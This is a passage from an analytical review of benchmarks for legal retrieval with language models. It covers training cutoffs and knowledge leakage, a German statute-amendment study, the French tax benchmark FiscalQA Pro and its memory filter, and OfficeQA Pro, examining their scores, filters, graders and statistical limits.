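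The leaderboard's monthly scores show that a model's knowledge can fade gradually. GPT-5, with a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024, scored 1.46 on events from June 2024, 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September, 0.29 for November and 0.03 for December. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, but its score fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.21 for March 2025 and zero for June. Each month has only about 30 questions, so small differences between months mean little, but these declines are too large to be noise.

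For a test of retrieval, the greater problem is a model that knows about events after its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.11 on events in March 2022, six months after its stated cutoff, and 0.18 on events in May. A benchmark that used laws from early 2022 to rule out memory would have failed with this model. *FinCutBench* tested ten current models and found the same problem in two from OpenAI, whose boundaries were four and two months later than their stated dates. Gemini's boundary matched its stated date, March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary matched its reliable date of February 2025 rather than its training-data date of July.

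### Old versions in new training data

News questions show when a model stops knowing about events. Statutes are different because each one exists in many versions. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that a model can have a different "effective cutoff" for each source in its training data. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

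where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each of the *N* word fragments in turn. Low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text or something similar. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. The effective cutoff is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity. Unlike LLMLagBench, this method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

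For the Pythia models, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The dataset's developers had deliberately included that copy three times. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its lowest point was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from versions before 2023. Large web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ only slightly.

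Cheng and colleagues group legal texts with Wikipedia as sources that people keep revising. Their example is someone who asks for tax advice from a model whose knowledge of the tax code is a year older than its stated cutoff. A model may therefore give the superseded version of a statute even when the amendment is in its training data, just as some models have learned about Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of provinces and wards but don't apply it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a similar lag in OLMo 2, whose training data run to about 2023. When asked about 18 recurring facts, OLMo 2 often gave answers that had been right in earlier years.

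An effective cutoff can't rule out memory because it dates the version of a text that a model learned best, and the model may also have trained on newer versions. RedPajama's effective cutoff was 2019, but the model had also trained on the 2023 text and could have learned a fact from it. A test of retrieval needs the date of the newest version the model could have trained on.

### Can a prompt impose an earlier cutoff?

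If the real cutoff is uncertain, researchers could instead tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. They could then test any past amendment, however well the model could recall it. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such instructions fail. Its four tasks are predicting share prices, dating unexpected events, stating facts about a topic and listing research papers. For the first two, the researchers first check that the model can answer correctly without a date restriction, since it can't leak what it never learned.

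In the events task, the prompt sets the current date to 7 days, 30 days or a year before an event, and the model has to give the exact date of the event. A correct answer counts as leakage. The table compares a prompt that only sets the date with one that also forbids using later information.

| Model and prompt | 7 days | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
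| GPT-4o, explicit ban | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explicit ban | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, explicit ban | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

These rates may overstate the problem, because a question about when a disaster happened reveals that it did. Asking the model to check its answer for later information and try again reduced Gemini's rates to 20.0%, 7.1% and 3.8%. But when models had to list notable papers published before a given date, leakage stayed above 38% with every prompt.

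Less leakage can also come with much worse answers. When GPT-4o predicted share prices, the explicit ban reduced its leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491.

It is harder to make a model ignore later knowledge when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. This worked about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly for a later fact, and 70% when it asked for the meaning of a word that had since changed. It worked only 19.2% of the time when the later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model with a pretend cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the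 cutoff. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did much better on these indirect questions, succeeding roughly 50% and 70% of the time respectively.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On 900 historical events, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's average success rate from 72% to 90%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the original prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of the indirect questions they selected, compared with 14% in the earlier study.

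Most legal test questions are indirect in the same way. They describe a tenant's email or a taxpayer's income, and the model must work out that an amendment changes the result. Newer reasoning models may leak less than the ones in these studies, but even a 10% failure rate would make it hard to tell whether a correct answer came from retrieval, so a pretend cutoff is a poor substitute for a real one.

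### How much margin to leave

A reasonable rule is to use only changes that first became public at least six months after the stated end of the training data or the last measured boundary, whichever is later. Taking the later date protects against measured boundaries that are too early because of refusals or poor recall. Six months from the stated date would be enough for the two OpenAI models in FinCutBench, but it would have been slightly too short for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the measured boundary is needed as well.

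Prior and colleagues chose amended German provisions by the date the new version took effect, so a model could have learned some of them from text published before that date. If a developer gives no cutoff, the release date is a safe substitute for a model with downloadable weights, because those weights can't change after release. It is less safe for a commercial service, because the developer may update the model. A closed-book run on the finished questions is still worth doing, as it was in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, where the model already knew the German hospital thresholds.

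The margin takes up much of the time a model is current. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a date of June 2026 for all four of its current models. Suppose a country publishes ten suitable amendments a month and a researcher tests one of these models at the start of December. The table shows the number of questions left and the standard error of the score, assuming a true accuracy of 50%.

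| Margin | Usable questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 7 points |
| 2 months | 30 | 9 points |
| 4 months | 10 | 16 points |
| 6 months | 0 | – |

A researcher who can't wait could use a two-month margin and drop any question that the model answers correctly closed-book. But this would also drop lucky guesses, which would make the closed-book score zero by construction and exaggerate the gain from retrieval.

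Testing an older model is often better because there are more legal changes to ask about. A model whose training data end in mid-2024 leaves about two years of amendments even after a six-month margin. That is plenty for comparing search tools, though the results may not carry over to the newest models. When several models take the same test, the questions can cover only changes made after the latest cutoff among them. Using a separate period for each model, based on its own cutoff, yields more questions but makes the scores harder to compare. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Llama 2 produced the most outdated answers of six models, but it also had the earliest cutoff, so its information had the most time to become outdated.

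## German statutes amended after the cutoff

Prior and colleagues built 312 questions from old and new versions of German provisions, including one about a tenant's emailed objection. In 115 of them, a recent amendment governs the case, so a model that knows only the older text should get the answer wrong. In the other 197, the events happened before an amendment, so applying the current text leads to the wrong result.

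### From two versions of a provision to a case

Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of its statutes as they stood on past dates. Prior and colleagues therefore used buzer.de, a private website that keeps successive versions of federal provisions with the dates they took effect. They drew on six statutes: the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act, the Federal Building Code and the Commercial Code.

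For the post-cutoff questions, a program picks a random provision with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024 and pairs that version with the previous one. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checks whether the difference is substantive, such as a new deadline, amount or requirement. If the amendment only tidies the wording, the program picks another provision. Otherwise Gemini writes a short case, dated after the change, and a reference answer. In Section 574b, for example, the amendment replaced "in writing" with "in text form", and Gemini wrote a case about a tenant who sends an email. The question doesn't mention the amendment, so the model being tested has to work out from the date that the new rule applies.

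The same method in reverse produced 113 pre-amendment questions. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the exception allowing such orders for certain traffic offences did not take effect until 24 August that year.

Another 84 pre-amendment questions involve several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. For example, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but under the current cap of €1.5 million, the auditor would be liable for the whole loss. This group has no post-cutoff counterpart because too few provisions had changed since November 2024.

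Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and kept 312, or 45%. They had four main reasons for rejecting a draft:

- the amendment was only editorial
- the question was really several separate questions
- both versions led to the same legal result
- the reference answer contained legal errors

Gemini had already classified every one of these amendments as substantive, so its check was clearly not enough.

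Among the accepted questions, 39 belong to duplicate pairs, which use different stories to test the same amendment. Prior and colleagues kept them to check whether models answer consistently. The pairs also make the set effectively a little smaller than its number of questions, because a model that has learned one amendment can answer both questions in a pair correctly.

### Results on the new law

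Each model answered under four conditions. One was closed-book, and another let the model decide whether to use its developer's web search. The other two used RAG systems with a date filter. Both systems extract the as-of date from the question by pattern matching, discard every version of the law not in force on that date, and have the model name the relevant statute. One system then converts the question and the provisions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieves the provisions that contain the six closest passages. The other has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

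A second Gemini model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its legal reasoning, the provisions it relied on and whether it applied the right version of them. The table gives the percentage of the 115 post-cutoff answers that got full marks.

| Condition | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | Reasoning | Version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Reasoning | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40 | 0 | 14 | 24 | 0 | 5 |
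| Web search | 47 | 3 | 17 | 63 | 17 | 56 |
| Date filter, table of contents | 83 | 46 | 73 | 83 | 50 | 71 |
| Date filter, embeddings | 83 | 50 | 75 | 87 | 51 | 70 |

Retrieval from the dated collection greatly helped both models, and the search method made little difference. Prior and colleagues conclude that finding the law of the right period matters more than how the system searches. When they removed the date filter on a subset of questions, they saw "a substantial drop in accuracy", but they give no figure. For the post-cutoff questions, a collection of only current law would presumably have worked as well as the filter.

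The comparison with web search is uneven. The collection always contained the right provision, because it held the same texts that Gemini had used to write the questions, while web search had to find the provision among everything else online. In the tenant's case, it could certainly be found online, because Haufe, a German legal publisher, has a commentary that gives the old form, the new form and the date of the change.

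ChatGPT-5.1 gained very little from searching. With search, it got 54 outcomes right instead of 46 and applied the right version of the statute in 19 answers instead of 16. Perhaps it often didn't search, since a model with high confidence in the old rule is less likely to look it up. A count of its searches would settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

The study has no gold-passage condition, which makes the remaining errors hard to explain. With the filter on, every provision the system retrieved was in the version valid on the relevant date, but 25% to 30% of the answers still did not get full marks for the version. The search may have missed the provision, the model may have answered from memory, or the grader may have been strict.

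### Why 40% shows so little knowledge

Guessing alone could produce ChatGPT-5.1's 40%, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the version scores confirm that the model knew little of the new law. It reached the correct outcome in 46 closed-book answers but got full marks for the version in only 16, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes came with a wrong or partly wrong version of the law. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figure is at least 22 of 28 correct outcomes. For example, a model that doesn't know the new rule could still correctly accept the tenant's email because it wrongly believes that an email counts as "in writing" under the old one.

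The 0% for reasoning is the share of closed-book answers that earned full marks. Their average reasoning scores were low but above zero, at roughly 0.2 for ChatGPT-5.1 and 0.1 for Claude. Even with the law available, only about half of the answers earned full marks, so the relevant drop is from about 50% to 0%.

The prompt also affected the scores. It told models to answer only from the legal texts provided, and to return a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. The closed-book condition provided no legal texts, so a model that took the instruction literally would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and so had no chance of guessing those answers correctly. It was right on 30% of the 93 questions it answered. If it had guessed on the other 22 and got half of them right, its score would have been about 34% instead of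 24%, closing more than half of the gap between the two models. A good part of that gap therefore reflects how the models followed an odd instruction, not how much German law they knew.

### When the older law governs

Prior and colleagues used newer models for the pre-amendment questions. The table gives the percentage of fully correct outcomes, with the number of refusals in brackets.

| Model and question type | Closed-book | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, embeddings |
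|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2, one provision | 50 (1) | 47 (0) | 73 (15) | 73 (11) |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several | 43 (3) | 39 (0) | 62 (12) | 57 (20) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one provision | 35 (25) | 64 (0) | 81 (1) | 79 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several | 26 (11) | 64 (0) | 79 (0) | 74 (0) |
| DeepSeek v3.2, one provision | 37 (19) | 40 (1) | 44 (1) | 50 (2) |
| DeepSeek v3.2, several | 27 (14) | 30 (1) | 45 (2) | 39 (2) |

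Date-filtered retrieval again gave the best results, but these scores don't show that a model can choose the right version of a statute itself, because the filter has already selected it. Even with the right text, DeepSeek v3.2 did no better than chance on yes/no questions.

Refusals distort this table as well. With embeddings, ChatGPT-5.2 dropped from 73% correct on single-provision questions to 57% on questions with several provisions. Prior and colleagues found a statistically significant decline only for this combination of model and method. But most of the decline comes from refusals, which rose from 10% to 24%. On the questions it answered, the model was right 80% of the time with one provision and 75% with several. The refusals may have been sensible, because a model that may use only the supplied texts should decline to answer if the similarity search misses a provision the case depends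 on.

Prior and colleagues tested for recency bias, a preference for newer law where older law governs. They split the questions by the date of the facts, which range from March 2005 to June 2024. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions dated after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, and averaged over all conditions it was only 0.04 to 0.06.

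Prior and colleagues attribute this difference to search tools that favour fresh pages, which fits other experiments in which language models ranked a passage higher when it carried a newer date. Other explanations are possible. Fewer web pages may describe the law of 2008 than the law of 2020, and the statute that applies to an older case may have more later versions to confuse it with. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed. Counting the answers that applied the current text to an old case would give more direct evidence than a difference in outcomes.

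They recommend treating the date as a hard constraint on retrieval. That works when the date of the facts determines which version governs, as it does for the tenant, but transitional rules can keep an older version in force for some cases. The act that changed Section 574b also relaxed the form required for long commercial leases from 1 January 2025. For existing leases, it kept the old version in force for another year unless the parties amended the lease. If a dispute over an unamended 2023 lease arose in March 2025, a filter set to that month would discard the text that governed it. Cases with several dates are also difficult. A tenant might receive notice in December 2024 and object in January 2025, and a pattern that finds both dates doesn't show which one matters.

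### Public before the cutoff

The study counts the amendment to Section 574b as post-cutoff because it took effect after 1 November 2024, but the Federal Law Gazette published the text on 29 October, three days before the cutoff. The amendment, which replaces "in writing" with "in text form", is one line of a large act to reduce paperwork, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). The act's last article puts most of it into force at the start of the quarter after publication.

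The change to Section 574b was public even before the gazette published it. The Bundesrat (2024), the chamber of the state governments, printed the government's bill in March, and the bill contains the change word for word. People also discussed the draft in public. Artz, an expert who submitted a statement to the Bundestag, the elected chamber, had no objection to letting tenants use text form.

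The two models' cutoffs fall in the middle of this process. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-5.1* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* lists Claude's as the end of October 2024 but adds that the training data include web text through November. Prior and colleagues state that both models' training data precede 1 November, but by Anthropic's account this is wrong for Claude.

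| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Government bill with the new wording |
| 26 September 2024 | The Bundestag passes the act |
| 30 September 2024 | Stated cutoff of GPT-5.1 |
| 18 October 2024 | The Bundesrat approves the act |
| 29 October 2024 | Publication in the Federal Law Gazette |
| End of October 2024 | Stated knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| 1 November 2024 | Cutoff used in the study |
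| November 2024 | End of Claude Sonnet 3.7's web training data |
| 1 January 2025 | New Section 574b takes effect |
| 20 February 2025 | The tenant's email |

GPT-5.1 could have trained on the bill, and Claude on the gazette and any November articles for landlords about the changes due in the new year. With a six-month margin after the training data ends, a question on Section 574b would be safe only for models whose data ends by mid-September 2023.

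Other questions probably have the same problem, because the act also amends the Commercial Code, the Fiscal Code and the Income Tax Act, bringing the total to four of the study's six statutes. Prior and colleagues don't say how many of the 115 questions come from this act, but the share could be large because they found relatively few recent amendments.

The early publication seems to have done little harm. In the closed-book run, neither model gave an answer with fully correct reasoning, and few answers applied the right version of the law. Claude, whose training data run later, did worse on the version than ChatGPT-5.1, though its refusals explain some of the gap. If late coverage had taught the models the new rules, Claude should have done better. One changed phrase in a 35-page act probably teaches a model little when years of leases, judgments and advice pages repeat the old rule. The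 in-force date did not keep the new law out of the training data, so the reason to trust the results is the closed-book run.

### Expired for current models

Current models no longer need retrieval to answer the post-cutoff questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and all four models in Anthropic's October 2026 line-up have a cutoff of June 2026. Prior and colleagues published their study in May 2026, so the amendments they used were almost certainly public by those cutoffs.

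Before the study came out, the tenancy change was already too old to serve as a post-cutoff test for some newer models. Anthropic dates the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the pre-amendment test, to August 2025, seven months after the change took effect, so the post-cutoff test had to use older models.

An expired question can still be used closed-book to test whether a newer model has learned the current Section 574b or still repeats the rule that most of its training text describes. But the dataset is public on GitHub, so a rise in closed-book scores from one model to the next could also come from contamination.

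The pre-amendment questions don't go out of date in the same way, because they never depended on the model not knowing the amendment. A model may know both versions of the rule on blood samples and still apply the wrong one to March 2017. However, contamination affects these questions just as much.

Anyone with the pipeline can run it again from a later date, but most of the work is in the review. If reviewers again accepted 45% of the drafts, another 115 questions would take about 257 drafts, and somebody with legal training would have to check each one against two versions of the statute.

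### Can a model grade these answers?

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assigned all of these scores. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, object that such a judge "inherits the very temporal bias it scores". If the judge has learned the same rule from the wrong period as the model under test, it may accept a fluent answer that applies that rule. They avoid this problem in their benchmark of French tax law by checking answers for fixed values.

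Prior and colleagues compared their judge with a legal expert, who independently graded 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Agreement was strong, with a kappa of 0.751 and an average difference of 0.12 on the 0–1 scale. The judge was not noticeably harsher or more generous than the expert overall. On outcomes alone, kappa was 0.860.

The judge is also given the reference answer, so it doesn't have to rely on its own memory of the law. In the tenant example, that answer explains that the February 2025 version requires only text form. The judge could still overlook or override the reference and accept an answer based on the old rule, but this risk is much smaller than when a model grades from memory. Cymbler and colleagues argue this point but don't test it on the German answers.

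Still, the overall kappa doesn't fully answer their objection. Agreement was 0.733 to 0.805 for the retrieval systems but only 0.593 to 0.639 for closed-book and web answers, which are most likely to apply the wrong version of a statute. The expert graded 48 closed-book answers across all three question types, so probably fewer than 20 of them concerned post-cutoff amendments. With only one expert, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement would also arise between two lawyers. That matters most for the choice of provisions, where kappa was lowest (0.549) and lawyers can reasonably disagree.

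The study's main result probably holds even if the judge shares the models' bias. A judge that favours the old tenancy rule would overrate closed-book answers that apply it, and might underrate retrieval answers that apply the new one. Both errors would make the gap between memory and retrieval look smaller than it is. A judge that favours current law would have the same effect in the pre-amendment test. The exact scores are less reliable, particularly the differences between closed-book and web answers.

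Experts could test the judge directly with fairly little work by picking out a few dozen answers that apply the wrong version of a statute and counting how often the judge gave them full marks. Replacing the judge with a check against fixed values would be harder for questions like the tenant's. A program can check a tax rate, but the words "text form" appear both in answers that call it sufficient and in answers that call it insufficient.

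## French tax law across 93 years of versions

The 209 scored questions in FiscalQA Pro, the French tax benchmark by Cymbler and colleagues, ask for past figures, such as an allowance or a threshold as it stood on a date between 1989 and 2025. Most of these figures were public long before the models' cutoffs, but they are obscure enough that models rarely remember them. The benchmark therefore doesn't depend on training cutoffs, unlike the German post-cutoff questions.

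The questions come with a collection of 32,436 versions of 8,076 articles from the General Tax Code, its four annexes and the Book of Tax Procedures. The article histories, with start and end dates for every version, come from Légifrance, France's official legal database. An article has four versions on average, but article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94. The dates run from 1938 to 2031 because the database already includes versions that recent finance laws have scheduled for later years. Coverage of the early decades is sparse, and the only 1938 start date comes from an older decree that the article replaced.

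### Why similarity search cannot tell versions apart

Article 219 of the General Tax Code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022.

If a user asks for the 2018 rate, a similarity search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. All versions of article 219 have the same number, the same subject and nearly the same wording, so their embeddings are almost identical. They differ in the rate, which the user can't include in the question because it is what they want to know.

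Suppose a search compares texts by their word counts, and two versions each contain 300 different words and share 299 of them. Their cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness that runs from 0 to 1 here, is 299/300, or 0.997. If a ten-word question shares eight words with both versions, its similarity to each is 8/√(10 × 300), or 0.146, so this search can't rank one above the other. Embeddings capture more than word counts, and a year in the text might help distinguish the versions, but it might also mislead, since the 2019 version could mention 2018 too. Cymbler and colleagues state that successive versions are each other's nearest neighbours, but they give no measurements.

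Their retriever therefore uses similarity only to find the article. It searches the first, middle and last versions of each article by keyword and by embedding, merges the two rankings and keeps the top five articles. A separate step then uses the start and end dates to fetch the version of each article in force on the question's date. For the corporate tax question, the search could find article 219 through its 2022 text, and the date lookup would still return the 2018 text.

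### Two filters that select obscure figures

A program scanned the version histories for amounts and rates that changed from one version to the next. Cymbler and colleagues wrote the questions and answers from these changes themselves, and a French tax professional reviewed them. The team then kept only the questions that passed two filters.

Eleven models answered each question closed-book, four times each, and the memory filter removed the question if any model gave the right value even once. The current-text filter kept a question only if its answer no longer appeared in the version of the article now in force. Of the 209 scored questions, 208 meet this condition, and the other is a control.

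The evidence that a model doesn't know an answer is therefore its failure to give that answer when asked, not its training cutoff. This makes decades of past law usable and avoids the problem of unreliable cutoff dates. But the memory filter covers only those eleven models, so anyone using the questions with another model has to run it again.

The filters also determine which taxes the benchmark covers. Cymbler and colleagues left the corporate tax rate out of the scored questions because leading models "reliably memorize" such headline figures. This seems inconsistent with their opening example, in which a leading model asked for the 2018 rate reliably but wrongly answers 25%. They chose figures such as the flat-rate tax on each installation in an energy or telecoms network. Local business and housing taxes account for 102 of the 209 questions, and a single article accounts for 34.

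### Two low scores that the filters produced

An answer is correct under strict scoring if it gives both the right article number and the right value. The table shows average strict accuracy over the eleven models.

| What the model received | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 3.0% | 0.0–12.0% |
| The right article, in its current version | 2.7% | 0.5–10.5% |
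| The right article, in the right version | 99.1% | 94.7–100.0% |
| Results from the full retriever | 98.3% | 95.2–99.5% |

Scores are more than 96 points higher with the right version of the law than with the current version. Much of this gap results from the test's design, because the current text doesn't contain the answer. The closed-book score is low because the memory filter had already removed every question that a model answered. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the first two results "construction checks rather than surprising measurements".

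The results therefore don't show that models know 3% of past French tax law, or that a legal search tool with only current law fails 97% of the time. Such a tool may work well when the relevant figure hasn't changed. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ for every model's gain from being given the right version, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because the current-text filter had made gains of that size almost inevitable.

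The memory filter also spoils comparisons between models. Cymbler and colleagues included two generations of Claude Opus and two of GPT-5 to test whether newer models would close the gap from memory, and they report that they didn't. But the filter used all four models, so it had already removed anything the newer ones reliably knew. Even so, GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% closed-book and GPT-5.4 only 1.4%, which suggests newer models may well know more. The two Opus models were about equal.

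Scores with the wrong version were less predetermined. Cymbler and colleagues had predicted scores below 10%, allowing that a model might work backwards from an inflation-indexed threshold to its earlier value. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7.7% closed-book to 10.5%, perhaps by doing this. GPT-5.5 fell from 12.0% to 8.1%, perhaps because it used a figure from the current text instead of one it half remembered. These changes are only six and eight answers, and each model answered each question once per condition, so they could also be due to chance.

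The closed-book score can't show why the models failed. Cymbler and colleagues attribute the failures to recency bias, since training data contain more about current law than about old law. They don't report how many wrong answers matched the current figure, which would be the sign of this bias, but they have published all the responses, so somebody could count the matches.

The two high scores show that models nearly always find the figure when they have the right version, so reading is not the obstacle. But the test makes reading fairly easy. It shortens each article to the 8,000 characters most relevant to the question, and Cymbler and colleagues checked in advance that the answer to each of the 209 questions was still there.

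An earlier abstract by Cymbler and colleagues reported results for 35 questions and four models. Average accuracy was about 7% closed-book, 11% with current law, 87% with the right version and 83% with the full retriever. The original system kept only the first 6,000 characters of each article, which cut off the answer in a few long ones. Fixing this must have contributed to the rise from 87% to 99%, but it isn't clear how much, because the questions and models also changed.

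### How half-remembered figures pass the memory filter

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question one time in four. The chance that it fails four times in a row, so that the question survives the filter, is

(3/4)⁴ = 81/256 ≈ 32%

Out of 100 such questions, about 32 would survive, and the model would then answer about eight of them correctly in the actual test. In general, if the model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each attempt, a question survives with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. The probability that it survives and the model then answers it correctly is *p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

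| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Question survives | Survives, then answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 66% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 32% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The filter works well on figures that a model usually recalls, but poorly on those it recalls only occasionally. Testing several models helps. If two models each recall the correct figure one time in four, the question passes the filter only 10% of the time.

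In the closed-book test, at least one model gave the right value for 37 of the 209 questions, although no model had done so during filtering. Cymbler and colleagues attribute this to random variation and to models working the value out, rather than to memorisation. They argue that a memorised value would have appeared in all four attempts, but this holds only for firmly memorised values. A value that a model recalls one time in four is also partly memorised, and would often pass the filter.

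The correct answers also cluster on certain questions, which suggests that some figures are easier to recall or reconstruct than others. The published percentages imply that the eleven models gave 68 correct closed-book answers in total, on at most 37 different questions. If each model's correct answers had fallen on questions at random, they would have covered about 60.

Cymbler and colleagues ran six of the eleven models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so each model's four attempts were effectively one. They argue that this setting makes the filter stricter, since a memorised answer would certainly appear. But it also means that the closed-book test largely repeated an attempt that the model had already failed. All six scored 1.4% or less. The three models with the highest scores, GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Claude Opus, gave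 varying answers.

One of the tested models, Qwen 3 235B, was not used to filter the questions. It replaced the smaller Qwen 2.5 72B, which became unavailable after the questions were chosen. It got two questions right, or 1.0%, though a note in the paper contradicts the results table by giving its score as 0.0%. This is some evidence that the questions are hard to answer from memory even for a model that had no part in selecting them, but a single model can't establish it. A better design would keep several models out of the filter and use only those to measure closed-book accuracy.

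### Scoring by article number and exact value

A program checks each response for two items, which in the corporate tax example are the number 219 and a value within a small tolerance of 33.333%. Unlike the German study, this method doesn't need a model as judge, and anyone who disputes the stored answer can check it against the statute.

The article number adds almost nothing to the test, because 175 of the 209 questions (83.7%) already contain it and a model can repeat it. Besides strict accuracy, Cymbler and colleagues report the average share of the two items, article number and value, that a response contains. A model that repeats the article number and gets the value wrong scores 50% on this measure, and the closed-book average was 49.7%. Strict accuracy doesn't have this problem, since counting only the value gives the same closed-book score of 3.0%.

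Including the article number in the question also makes retrieval easier, since a keyword search can match it directly. Cymbler and colleagues don't give separate results for the 34 questions without the number, but the number explains little of the retriever's success, because the retriever missed the right version for only two questions in the whole set. Even if both were among those 34, it found the right version for the other 32, or 94%.

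The retriever may have had another advantage. Its embedding model had trained on text from four of the 33 articles in the scored set, and those four account for 28 questions. Cymbler and colleagues checked that none of the old values appeared in the training text, but training on an article's current text could still help the model find that article.

The scoring formula checks whether the right value appears in the response but not whether wrong ones do, so an answer that listed every corporate tax rate since 2018 would pass. Each scored question also has a single date, so the questions can't test whether a system can compare the law before and after a reform, or find an article "in its version prior to" a certain act, as French courts often need to.

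### The unreleased retriever

Rose Cymbler and Daniel Guez work at Talia, a company in Paris, and Laurent Fabre works at Databricks, a US data software company. The full retriever is proprietary, and its embedding model, index and code have not been released. Other researchers can rescore the published responses behind its 98.3% score, but they can't run it on new questions. They can rerun the other three conditions, including the one that scored 99.1%.

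The conclusion that legal search should be organised by date favours a system the researchers had already built, which is a reason for caution about the exact score. The central idea is easy to test independently, because the version histories are public and looking up a version by date is simple. The study doesn't compare its retriever with an ordinary keyword search followed by the same date lookup. Since most questions name the article, that simpler system might do nearly as well.

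### The same filter on US Treasury figures

The memory filter comes from *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a Databricks benchmark of 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, which began in 1939. One question asks for a linear regression on income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. While choosing questions, the researchers found that models had memorised "a surprising breadth of historical financial statistics". Some models could state from memory the average forward interest rates implied by Treasury yields in December 1995.

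Opsahl-Ong and colleagues filtered the questions with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, then tested the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They note that the newer Claude and GPT models can answer some questions from memory that the older ones couldn't. Obscure questions therefore also become less useful for testing lookup as new models are released, even though the facts are decades old. Still, all three newer models scored below 3% closed-book. Because none of them was used for filtering, these scores are better evidence of obscurity than the 3.0% on the French questions.

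When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accepted answers within 5% of the right figure, closed-book scores rose to between 17% and 24%. The models' answers were often close but not exact. An approximate figure may be useful to an economist, but a taxpayer just above a threshold needs the exact one.

The two benchmarks have similar closed-book scores but very different scores with documents. The *OfficeQA Pro* results below are for agents, which can search files and run calculations over several steps. They worked from text that software had extracted from the scanned pages.

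| Condition | *OfficeQA Pro* | FiscalQA Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Under 3% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval from the full collection | 29–56% | 98.3% |
| Right pages or article version supplied | 47–67% | 99.1% |

Most of the difference comes from what the questions require. A French question usually needs one figure from one clean piece of text. A Treasury question may need several figures from badly scanned tables and then a statistical calculation, so an agent can fail even when it has the right pages.

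The low retrieval scores on the Treasury questions are also partly a result of how the questions were selected. After the memory filter left 246 questions, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues moved the 113 that both of their test agents had answered correctly into a separate, easier set. Cymbler and colleagues didn't remove questions that their retriever could answer.

Web search helped little on the Treasury questions, where the best score with search was 11.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of output space before giving a final answer in about 80% of cases, so its failures don't show that the figures were missing from the web.

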